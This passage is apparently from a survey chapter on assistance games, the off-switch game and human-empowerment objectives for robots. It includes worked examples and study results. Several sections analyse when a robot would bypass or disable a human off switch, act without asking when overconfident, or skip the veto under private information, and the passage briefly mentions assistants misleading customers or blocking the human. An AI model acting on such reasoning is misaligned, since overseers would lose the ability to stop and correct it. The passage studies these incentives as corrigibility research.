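$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi, H(\pi)) \;\ge\; V(\pi_{\text{off}}, H(\pi_{\text{off}}))$$

The inequality holds because $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is one of the policies on the left. It is strict when the person moves to goals that some other policy would serve better. That policy might change the person's goals again, but this cannot make the result worse, because in this model the person chooses goals to maximise the same value as the robot. Anticipating the change might not help with people who choose their goals less well. Many assistants do not anticipate it. For instance, the cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues assumes that its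 partner sticks to one meal.

Patel and Chernova also tested household robots with a simulated user, played by a language model, who could accept, undo or change what the robot had done. Two earlier methods had scored 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1 on recorded behaviour, using a measure that combines missed and mistaken actions. With the simulated user, their scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. This shows how misleading a fixed human model can be. However, the user responded to the robot's mistakes but could not adopt new goals, so the experiment does not test how much a robot gains by anticipating them.

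## When only the human knows the goal

People often want help with something they can't fully describe. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a Markov game in which the human and the robot share a reward that only the human knows. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

The game has states, actions and transition probabilities like any other Markov game, plus a set $\Theta$ of possible goals. At the start, a goal $\theta$ is drawn at random. The human sees it, but the robot knows only the probability of each goal. Both players see every state and action, and both receive the same reward, $R(s,a^h,a^r;\theta)$. The robot's policy can depend on the human's actions but not on the rewards, because the rewards could reveal the goal.

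An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward from their behaviour. If a robot simply adopted that reward after watching someone make coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it makes the coffee for the person. The older method also assumes that people act as they would if no robot were learning from them, but people who act like that get worse help than they could.

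### Planning over beliefs about the goal

The robot's best action can depend on what the human has done so far as well as on the current state. The robot therefore keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every goal, and the value function becomes $V(s,b)$. Planning with hidden trust also used beliefs, but here the human knows the hidden quantity and benefits if the robot learns it.

To find the best pair of policies, imagine a coordinator who instructs both players before each step without knowing the goal. The coordinator gives the robot an action $a^r$ and gives the human a rule $\delta$, which names an action for each possible goal. The Bellman equation is then

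$$V(s,b)=\max_{\delta,\,a^r}\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\Big[R(s,\delta(\theta),a^r;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,\delta(\theta),a^r)\,V(s',b')\Big]$$

where $b'$ is the robot's belief after it sees the human's action. The robot knows the rule, so it can exclude every goal for which the rule would have named a different action.

The coordinator faces a POMDP with $|S|\times|\Theta|$ hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it can achieve anything a pair of policies can achieve in the game, and that in some optimal pair the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about the goal. An assistance game is usually far easier to solve than a cooperative game in which both players make private observations, because the human's private information is a single fact that never changes. The POMDP can still be enormous, since with five human actions and ten goals the coordinator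 has almost ten million rules to choose from at every step.

In an invented version of the search mission, the human has come either to rescue a casualty or to salvage records, and the robot can bring a stretcher or a crate. The right object is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. The robot thinks the two goals are equally likely, but it sees which door the human uses before it has to choose. By habit, people on a rescue use the front door 80 per cent of the time and people on a salvage job 30 per cent. If the human uses the front door, Bayes' rule gives

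$$P(\text{rescue}\mid\text{front})=\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.3}\approx 0.73$$

The robot should bring the stretcher, which is now worth 7.3 on average. If the human uses the back door, the probability of salvage is 0.78 and the crate is worth 7.8. The robot's help is worth 7.5 averaged over both doors, compared with 5 if the robot had to choose before the human moved.

### Why the human should teach

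The human in this example informs the robot by accident. If they instead used the front door for every rescue and the back door for every salvage job, the robot would always bring the right object. The human would have to break a habit on 20 per cent of rescues and 30 per cent of salvage jobs, but even if that lowered the total by 1 each time, the average total would be 9.75.

Teaching can also be better than acting as a perfect expert. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If $\theta = 0.49$, an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human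 instead makes one of each, their own supplies are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while an expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The same paper tests a larger version with simulated humans, who steer a robot around a grid before it has to act alone. An expert goes straight to the most rewarding place and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. A teacher visits other rewarding places too. Over 500 random reward functions, robots that had learned from teachers did significantly better than those that had learned from experts. They lost the least reward when they assumed that the human was moderately noisy. A robot that assumes the human acts at random learns nothing from what the human does, and one that assumes the human never makes mistakes can't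 distinguish between goals that have the same best route.

### Why the robot should expect to be taught

A robot can misjudge the human's goal if it treats a signal as ordinary behaviour. Suppose the robot in the stretcher example initially gives a rescue a 20 per cent probability. When the human uses the front door, a robot that expects habitual behaviour raises this to 40 per cent and still brings the crate. A robot that correctly treats the human's choice of door as a signal brings the stretcher instead.

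Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, build this into both policies. The human chooses an action with probability

$$\pi_h(a^h\mid s,b,a^r;\theta)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,b,a^h,a^r;\theta)\big)$$

This is the same kind of noisy choice as in the refined disuse model, with $\beta$ as the human's reliability. But $Q$ now includes the effect of the action on the robot's belief, so the human tends to choose informative actions. The robot interprets them using the same formula in Bayes' rule. The human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the human would act, so the algorithm has to solve for both together at each step, working backwards from the end.

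In a simulated kitchen, a human wants one of four meals and the robot has to work out which. The table shows how often the pair cooked the meal the human wanted.

| Human's reliability $\beta$ | Expert human, literal robot | Teaching human, robot that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

In a simpler kitchen with two recipes, the robot wrongly thinks the human wants salad. The human waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot learns little from this, but a robot that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup.

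Solving for such a pair of policies is slow. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a fast method for some games. In its example, a human and a robot have partly built a shape and will each add one more block. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

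Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability for shape A. A human acting alone always places a side block for A, and does so half the time for B. After seeing a side block, a literal robot therefore believes in A with probability

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is below one third, this is less than one half, and the robot completes shape B. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes B. A human who wants shape A therefore cannot get it.

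The method solves this with one round of best responses. It starts with the literal robot and assumes that this robot sometimes makes mistakes, especially when it is unsure. A human who wants B does better to start on top, since this removes the robot's doubt. A side block can then only mean A, and the improved robot acts on that. The result is optimal if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals, human actions and robot actions. The paperclip game doesn't meet the second condition, because the human has to give up some immediate reward to teach the robot.

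Critics have objected that a robot that expects to be taught is fragile, because it will misread people who are not teaching. The block game shows that such misreading can happen. The table gives the average reward when $b$ is 0.25, calculated from the game's payoffs.

| | Human acts as if alone | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot that expects teaching | 1.25 | 2 |

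The robot does better to expect teaching if the probability that the human is teaching is more than one third. In reply to the objection, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot is more responsive to the human whether or not its model is accurate. In the block game, a person who learns how this robot reacts can get either shape, but can get only one from the literal robot. This is a good argument for repeated use but a weaker one for a first encounter. The method has not yet been tested with people.

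### People who have not agreed on a code

The coordinator in the first calculation tells both players what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program people this way, though they suggest that the solutions might help to train people as teachers. Even willing teachers can be misunderstood, because several conventions may work equally well. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person with a red button and a blue one could press red to ask for a red object, or red to ask for a blue one. Either convention is optimal if both sides use it, although people tend to settle on the obvious one.

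Teachers also need to know what the learner already believes, but a person can't see a robot's probabilities. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues therefore give the simulated human an estimate of the robot's belief. A particle filter with 100 guesses infers that belief from the robot's actions. The human uses the estimate to decide what to teach, while the robot plans as if the estimate were correct.

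In a version of the kitchen game, the human's estimate and the robot's belief agreed after about 80 steps when $\beta$ was 10, 140 when it was 5 and 260 when it was 1. When $\beta$ was 0.5, the human acted too randomly for them to agree. Agreement alone was not enough for the robot to learn the goal. The robot finished more confident of the true goal when $\beta$ was 5 than when it was 10. Li and colleagues attribute this to highly rational humans taking fewer informative actions. In the earlier kitchen results, however, more reliable humans always did better, so the effect may depend on the algorithm. Both studies used simulated humans, and even 80 steps would be far too slow for a mission with 15 sites.

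Some designers avoid these difficulties by building robots that form no belief about the human's goal. Others let the robot form a belief but compute its best response to a realistic model of people instead of looking for the best pair of policies.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) took that approach in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. A human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. There are also over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. Each correct action on a block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

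An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error, learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it stopped placing them. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could learn to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

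AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. Its neural network has four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action. During training, a search program uses these predictions to simulate the results of possible actions, and the network learns to imitate the search's choices.

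The table shows the results with a simulated human on houses that were not in the training data.

| | House completed | Human's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

The assistant did equally well with the search turned off after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during the game.

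They also needed a good human model. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which had an experienced player as the assistant. A model trained to imitate the recordings predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated. After ten minutes it had completed 41 per cent of a house, compared with 80 per cent for real people. A model trained only to earn reward finished 99 per cent. The best compromise used the imitation model to guide a search for rewarding actions and finished 75 per cent.

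With this improved human model, AssistanceZero reduced the human's block actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced player reduced them only to 241. Laidlaw and colleagues then had people build the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with each AI assistant and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that the assistant often removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

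This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for real people. The approach depends on having a large collection of realistic goals to train on, which was available for houses. The study didn't include an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which led shop assistants to mislead customers.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the user into thinking it had succeeded would still earn a low reward. This removes the incentive that customer ratings created in the shop, as long as the assistant can't also fool the judge.

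### Learning with a guarantee

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) provides such a guarantee for a simpler setting with many separate rounds. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, then the assistant responds, having seen only the human's action. The preference can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do.

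The benchmark for the algorithms is the best fixed pair of rules chosen with hindsight, one for the human's actions and one for the assistant's replies. Over $T$ rounds, the players earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what that pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

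A joint plan is a list of pairs, each with a human action and the assistant's reply to it, and the human uses whichever pair best suits their current preference. Each new pair adds less value the more pairs the list already has, which is why fast algorithms can guarantee 63 per cent of the best list's value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

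The human's algorithm plans for both the human and the assistant, and it rarely changes the plan, so the assistant has time to learn its new responses by trial and error. The assistant needs to know little more than its own actions and the rewards it gets. The guarantee depends on the human following a prescribed algorithm, so it may not hold for people who teach in their own way.

### Giving the human a veto

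A robot that is trying to learn the human's goal may still have a reason to ignore an instruction to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this by adding a veto to a one-step assistance game. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth $U$ to both of them, and being switched off is worth 0. Only the human knows $U$.

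Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and that of the better alternative:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A perfect judge allows the action exactly when it does good, so the first term becomes $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it expects to do better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

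Suppose the search robot can break down a locked door. It assigns probability 0.6 to this being worth $+1$ to the human and 0.4 to it being worth $-1$. Acting immediately yields $0.6-0.4=0.2$ on average. Deferring to a human who judges perfectly yields 0.6, because the human prevents all the losses. The robot therefore has a higher expected payoff if its off switch works.

This depends on the veto carrying information. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would yield only 0.1, and the robot would do better to act immediately. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to make an AI accept being switched off by changing its reward. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an AI that had no preference between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The off-switch game instead gives the robot a reason to value the human's decision.

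### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision about the door with probability $\varepsilon$, whether breaking it down is good or bad. Deferring then yields

$$0.6(1-\varepsilon)-0.4\,\varepsilon=0.6-\varepsilon$$

This is less than the 0.2 from acting immediately once the human errs more than 40 per cent of the time.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $G$ the average gain if it is good and $L$ the average loss if it is bad. If the human wrongly stops a good action with probability $m$ and correctly stops a bad one with probability $c$, deferring is better than acting when

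$$(1-p)\,c\,L>p\,m\,G$$

The left side is the loss the human prevents, and the right side is the gain they block by mistake. An overcautious human who stops every bad action and half the good ones is still worth asking about the door, since 0.4 is more than 0.3. A permissive human who allows every good action and stops only a tenth of the bad ones is also worth asking. The 40 per cent limit applies only when both kinds of error are equally common.

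For a belief in the shape of a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human is clearly more likely to allow better actions. The second is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the child's decision would tell it almost nothing.

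### When the robot is wrongly confident

The toddler example is reassuring only because the car is right. In the door example, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, it does better to act than to defer when the human errs more than $1-p$ of the time. For example, a robot that is 99 per cent sure should not defer to a human who errs more than 1 per cent of the time.

Suppose the true probability is still 0.6 and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. Deferring would yield 0.55, but the overconfident robot acts without asking and gets 0.2. Even if the human did object, Bayes' rule would lower the robot's confidence only from 99 to 84 per cent, so it would treat the objection as a human mistake and still go ahead.

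*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Milli and colleagues, who found that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every instruction. This is true when the robot has a good model of the human, but a robot with a bad model would also conclude that it could serve the human better by sometimes disobeying.

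The usual reply is that designers should give the robot an accurate degree of uncertainty. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding extra uncertainty for safety made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss in value was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Designers can also let the robot consider a wider range of goals, which helps if its error came from leaving out the right one, but neither remedy helps a designer who doesn't know that the model is wrong.

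Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn elsewhere whether the action is good, it might disable the switch, find out, and only then decide whether to act.

A longer task creates another problem, because a human who switches the robot off when breaking down one door is a bad idea also removes its chance to propose the next door. That chance is worth 0.6 to the robot if the human is a perfect judge, so the robot would rather stay on and do nothing for the moment. Letting the human reject one door without switching the robot off removes much of the conflict, because switching it off then means that no later proposal is worth making either. But this again assumes that the human judges correctly, and the judgment now covers the rest of the mission.

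Asking takes time as well. If each question about a door lowers the payoff by more than 0.4, the robot should act without asking even a perfect judge. Few people would want an assistant that asked permission before every small action, so acting without asking is sometimes desirable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a penalty for sending a message. It also criticises the version by Wängberg and colleagues because its robot never learns the human's preferences.

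### When each side has private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its reward.

In their example, an AI has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

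| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell whether its code is legacy or modern. Their best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields $(-1+5)/4=1$ on average. The AI does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The human answers as before, and the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4=1.75$, which is higher than for any other pair of policies.

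Garber and colleagues prove that if either side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone without any loss. They also show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. A small change to their example illustrates this. If the human doesn't know the version either, the best possible average is 0.5, and the AI can achieve it by always asking a human who always agrees and so never uses the veto. Once the human learns the version, the best policy has the AI run legacy code without asking. The human then gets a better result but has fewer chances to use the veto.

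With full communication, the AI can tell the human which code it has, so the human can make every decision and the average reward rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that when messages are limited, adding communication sometimes makes the AI defer less, even though it never lowers the reward the two can achieve together. A designer who wants the AI to ask first may therefore have to make asking mandatory and accept a lower reward.

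## Rewarding the robot for what the human is able to achieve

An assistance game assumes that the human has a definite goal that the robot can learn by watching. This can fail because people change their minds and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a robot that forms no belief about the human's actual goal and has no task reward. Instead, it favours states from which the human could reach many goals. In the search mission, it would unlock doors and keep corridors clear without knowing why the team had come. The formulas below are from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which derives a revised version of this proposal from axioms.

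### From goals to power

A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the human has what they want. The robot needs a list of possible goals and a model of what the human would do if they had each one. The *goal-attainment capability* $C_g(s)$ is the discounted probability that a human who pursued $g$ from state $s$ would attain it:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in g\\ 0 & \text{if the game has ended outside } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[\,C_g(s')\,] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

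This resembles the Bellman equation for a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, but without a maximum. The human acts as the model predicts, mistakes included, and the robot follows a policy that doesn't depend on $g$.

The human's power is then

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

A human who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has a power of $\log_2 k$ bits. One axiom is that an equal delay to every goal must not change which of two states is better, so each capability has to enter the sum raised to some power $\zeta$. Another is that the human's total power in two unrelated games played side by side must equal the sum of the powers in each. Capabilities multiply across such games, so only a logarithm satisfies this axiom. A preference for reliable options requires $\zeta>1$.

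Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta=2$ for symmetry. If chance alone picks one of $k$ goals, the human's power is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. At $\zeta=2$ this equals $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the human's power under full control.

In an invented example, a human in a corridor may want to reach a casualty or fetch some records. These are in separate locked rooms, each one step away, and $\gamma_h=0.9$. The robot has time either to open the casualty's door or to loosen both doors, in which case each would open with probability 0.8.

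| Robot's action | Capability: casualty | Capability: records | Power with $\zeta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the casualty's door | 0.90 | 0 | −0.30 bits |
| Loosen both doors | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.05 bits |

Loosening both is better. If each loosened door gave way with probability 0.6, however, power would fall to −0.78 bits, and the robot should open the one door. An assistance-game robot that thought the two goals equally likely would still loosen both, because it would succeed 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. (The full theory requires every state to attain at least one listed goal, which keeps power from being negative. This example leaves that out, as do some of the paper's own.)

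With several people, the robot combines their individual powers $I_h$ into

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. With $\xi=1$, two people with one bit each give $P=0$. If one of them lost that last choice between two options, $P$ would be negative however much power the other gained. Long-term power $L$ treats time in a similar way. In the version that a computer can solve recursively,

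$$2^{-L(s)}=2^{-\eta P(s)}+\gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]$$

so a period of low power counts heavily even if a period of high power follows.

Finally, the robot chooses each action with probability

$$\pi_r(a^r\mid s)\propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a^r)},\qquad Q_r(s,a^r)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]$$

The policy is "soft" because it usually, but not always, picks the action with the highest $Q_r$. Heitzig and Potham chose a soft policy because any formula for power will miss something important, and a robot that fully maximised the formula could do great damage to whatever was left out. In the example, a robot with $\beta_r=5$ that counts only the human's power right after its move, with $\xi=\eta=1$, loosens both doors 77 per cent of the time.

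### Asking again before obeying

Suppose the human wants the robot to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$. The robot first commits to a number $k$. It asks $k$ times and acts if all the answers agree. Otherwise it starts a new round. In each round, the answers are all correct with probability $p_k=(1-\varepsilon)^k$ and disagree with probability $q_k=1-p_k-\varepsilon^k$. Adding up the chances of success in the first round, the second and so on gives

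$$C=\gamma_h^k p_k\big[1+\gamma_h^k q_k+(\gamma_h^k q_k)^2+\dots\big]=\frac{\gamma_h^k p_k}{1-\gamma_h^k q_k}$$

for each of the two goals. With $\gamma_h=0.99$ and a 10 per cent error rate, the results are:

| Consistent answers required | Robot finally does the right thing | Average number of questions | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

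The robot should therefore ask back once. A third answer would add too little accuracy to justify the extra time. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the robot should obey at once, and at 30 per cent it should ask back twice. At 50 per cent, it should again obey at once, because the answers carry no information.

The number of times the robot asks back depends on which rounds the model discounts. The 2025 version by Heitzig and Potham discounts only the failed rounds, and with the same figures its robot asks back twice.

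The calculation also includes only the human's power at the moment the robot chooses $k$. A robot that cares about the human's later power has another reason to keep asking, since the human still has both options until the robot acts. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot will eventually obey, because a human whose commands were never carried out would have no capability. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this robot never weighs the human's answer against its own opinion of what the human wants.

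### How many options to offer

A robot that wants people to have many choices might bury them in options. Here the model of human error limits the number. Suppose each of $k$ options attains a different goal and the human chooses by the noisy rule used earlier for advice, with reliability $\beta$. They pick the right option with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+k-1)$, so their power is

$$I=\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta+k-1}$$

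Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $1/k=\zeta/(e^\beta+k-1)$, and therefore

$$k^*=\frac{e^\beta-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta=2$ and $\zeta=2$, the best whole number of options is 6, which gives a power of 1.09 bits, compared with 0.63 for two options and 0.65 for twenty.

The menu is still larger than most people would like. With six options, this human picks the right one only 60 per cent of the time. With very reliable people, the robot keeps adding options until their accuracy falls to about $(\zeta-1)/\zeta$, which is one half at $\zeta=2$. Raising their accuracy to 90 per cent would require a $\zeta$ of about 10.

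### Why the robot makes commitments

People can use a robot better if they know how it will react. In the 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham, a robot can do task A or task B, and the human has two buttons. Ignoring delays and using $\zeta=2$, the robot's choices are:

- If it does A straight away, the capabilities are 1 and 0, and power is 0 bits.
- If it plans to react to the buttons but doesn't say how, the human has to guess. Both capabilities are one half, and power is −1 bit.
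- If it commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, a fully rational human has both capabilities at 1, and power is 1 bit.

The commitment is worth making if the human presses the right button more than 71 per cent of the time. To produce this incentive, the 2025 model assumes that the human expects the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not choose this assumption for realism.

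The 2026 paper gives a general argument for the case of one human and a robot that can commit to any deterministic policy. Let $\pi_r^*$ be the policy the robot would follow without a commitment. The argument compares the game without a commitment to the game in which the robot has committed to $\pi_r^*$.

1. Match every state $s$ of the uncommitted game with a state $\phi(s)$ in the committed game where everything else is the same. The human's goals must not depend on whether the robot has committed, so $s$ attains a goal exactly when $\phi(s)$ does.
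2. Suppose the human behaves in the committed game exactly as before. The robot also acts as before, and no other people are present to react to the commitment. Each goal is therefore exactly as attainable as it was.
3. Now let the human choose again. They must believe that the robot will not do anything it has ruled out, so they now predict its actions correctly. They must also be fully rational, so they choose the best policy for their goal, which is at least as good as the old one.

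If $V^n$ and $V^c$ are the human's values in the uncommitted and committed games, and $\pi^n$ and $\pi^c$ the policies the human chooses in them, the argument is

$$C_g(s)=V^{n}_{g,\pi^n}(s)=V^{c}_{g,\phi(\pi^n)}(\phi(s))\;\le\;V^{c}_{g,\pi^c}(\phi(s))=C_g(\phi(s))$$

The inequality is strict if the human had been wrong about the robot in a way that affected their choice. It can fail if the human misunderstands the commitment or makes more mistakes when given more information.

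Heitzig and Potham also conclude that $\pi_r^*$ is the best policy to commit to, but this doesn't follow, because the second step requires the robot to behave the same in both games. In the button example, the robot's best plan without a commitment is to do A regardless. Committing to that leaves the human's power at 0 bits, while labelling the buttons raises it to 1. As in games where the robot and human have different rewards, the best commitment may be to something the robot would not otherwise do. Greater capability also need not mean greater long-term power, because a better-informed human may move into states that leave them fewer options later. The result for $L$ therefore follows directly only if the robot counts just the power the human has right after the commitment.

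### Empowerment without goals

Most earlier work used a measure that doesn't depend on the person's goals. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry to future states. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of different future states the person could reach. It ignores human error and beliefs, so a robot that maximised it would give the person as many options as possible and have no reason to ask for confirmation or make commitments.

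The advantage of this reward is that nobody has to write a list of goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a version of empowerment to train language models as coding assistants. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) gives conditions under which an agent's average reward over many goals is at least proportional to the square root of its empowerment. One condition is that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, which is rarely true of what people want.

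Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove how the two measures are related. Let $G$ be the human's hidden goal, one of $N$ equally likely goals that exclude each other, and let $X$ be the sequence of states that results. Then

$$B(s)\;\le\;\mathbb{I}(G;X)\;\le\;\mathbb{I}(A^h\to X)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

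The second quantity, *goal revelation*, is the number of bits an observer learns about the goal by watching what happens. The third is the information that flows from the human's actual actions to the states, and the last is empowerment. The bounds hold for these reasons:

- If the human usually succeeds, an observer can guess that they wanted whatever they got. The guess is right with probability at least $2^{I(s)}/N$. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors in guessing to missing information, turns this into the lower bound $B(s)$, which rises with power.
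- The goal affects the world only through the human's actions, so the states cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions transmit.
- Empowerment is the maximum over every way the human could behave, including the way they do behave.

High power therefore guarantees some goal revelation, and high revelation guarantees some empowerment. Neither guarantee works in reverse.

In one counterexample, the human wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. The robot can either open the rooms or block them and let the human use a board of seven switches. With the board, the human has eight moves at each step, including doing nothing, so there are $8^3=512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, the human can enter any room at any step or stay outside, so there are 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, although nobody wants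 to flip them and the human could no longer reach any of their goals.

The other counterexample relabels the outcomes. Suppose the human has two possible goals and an interface delivers the chosen one 90 per cent of the time. If the outcomes are then swapped, so that asking for either gives the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits about the goal, but the human's capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0. A real person would probably notice and start asking for the opposite, but the model holds the human's behaviour fixed, so it describes someone who has not yet noticed.

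To see how often the measures disagree when neither problem is present, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. The bounds held in all 50,000 states, but the same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation in only 58 per cent of environments.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on revelation that a company could estimate from records of how people use its system and what each user was trying to do. If users achieve their goal 90 per cent of the time, and an average outcome would satisfy one in four of the possible goals, their behaviour reveals at least 1.37 bits. A system that reliably gave people the wrong thing would also score above zero, so the company would have to check the success rate separately. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound for monitoring and warn against using it as a reward.

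### A locked door and a bystander

The direct evidence for the power-maximising robot is one small simulation in the 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham. A locked door separates a simulated human on a grid from their goal. The robot doesn't know the goal and treats every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the doorway, where it would have blocked every goal on the other side. The experiment used a single map and no human participants, and any competent robot that knew the goal would have done much the same.

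In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how an assistant that helps one person affects another person nearby. They generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and some boxes that could block their way. They trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

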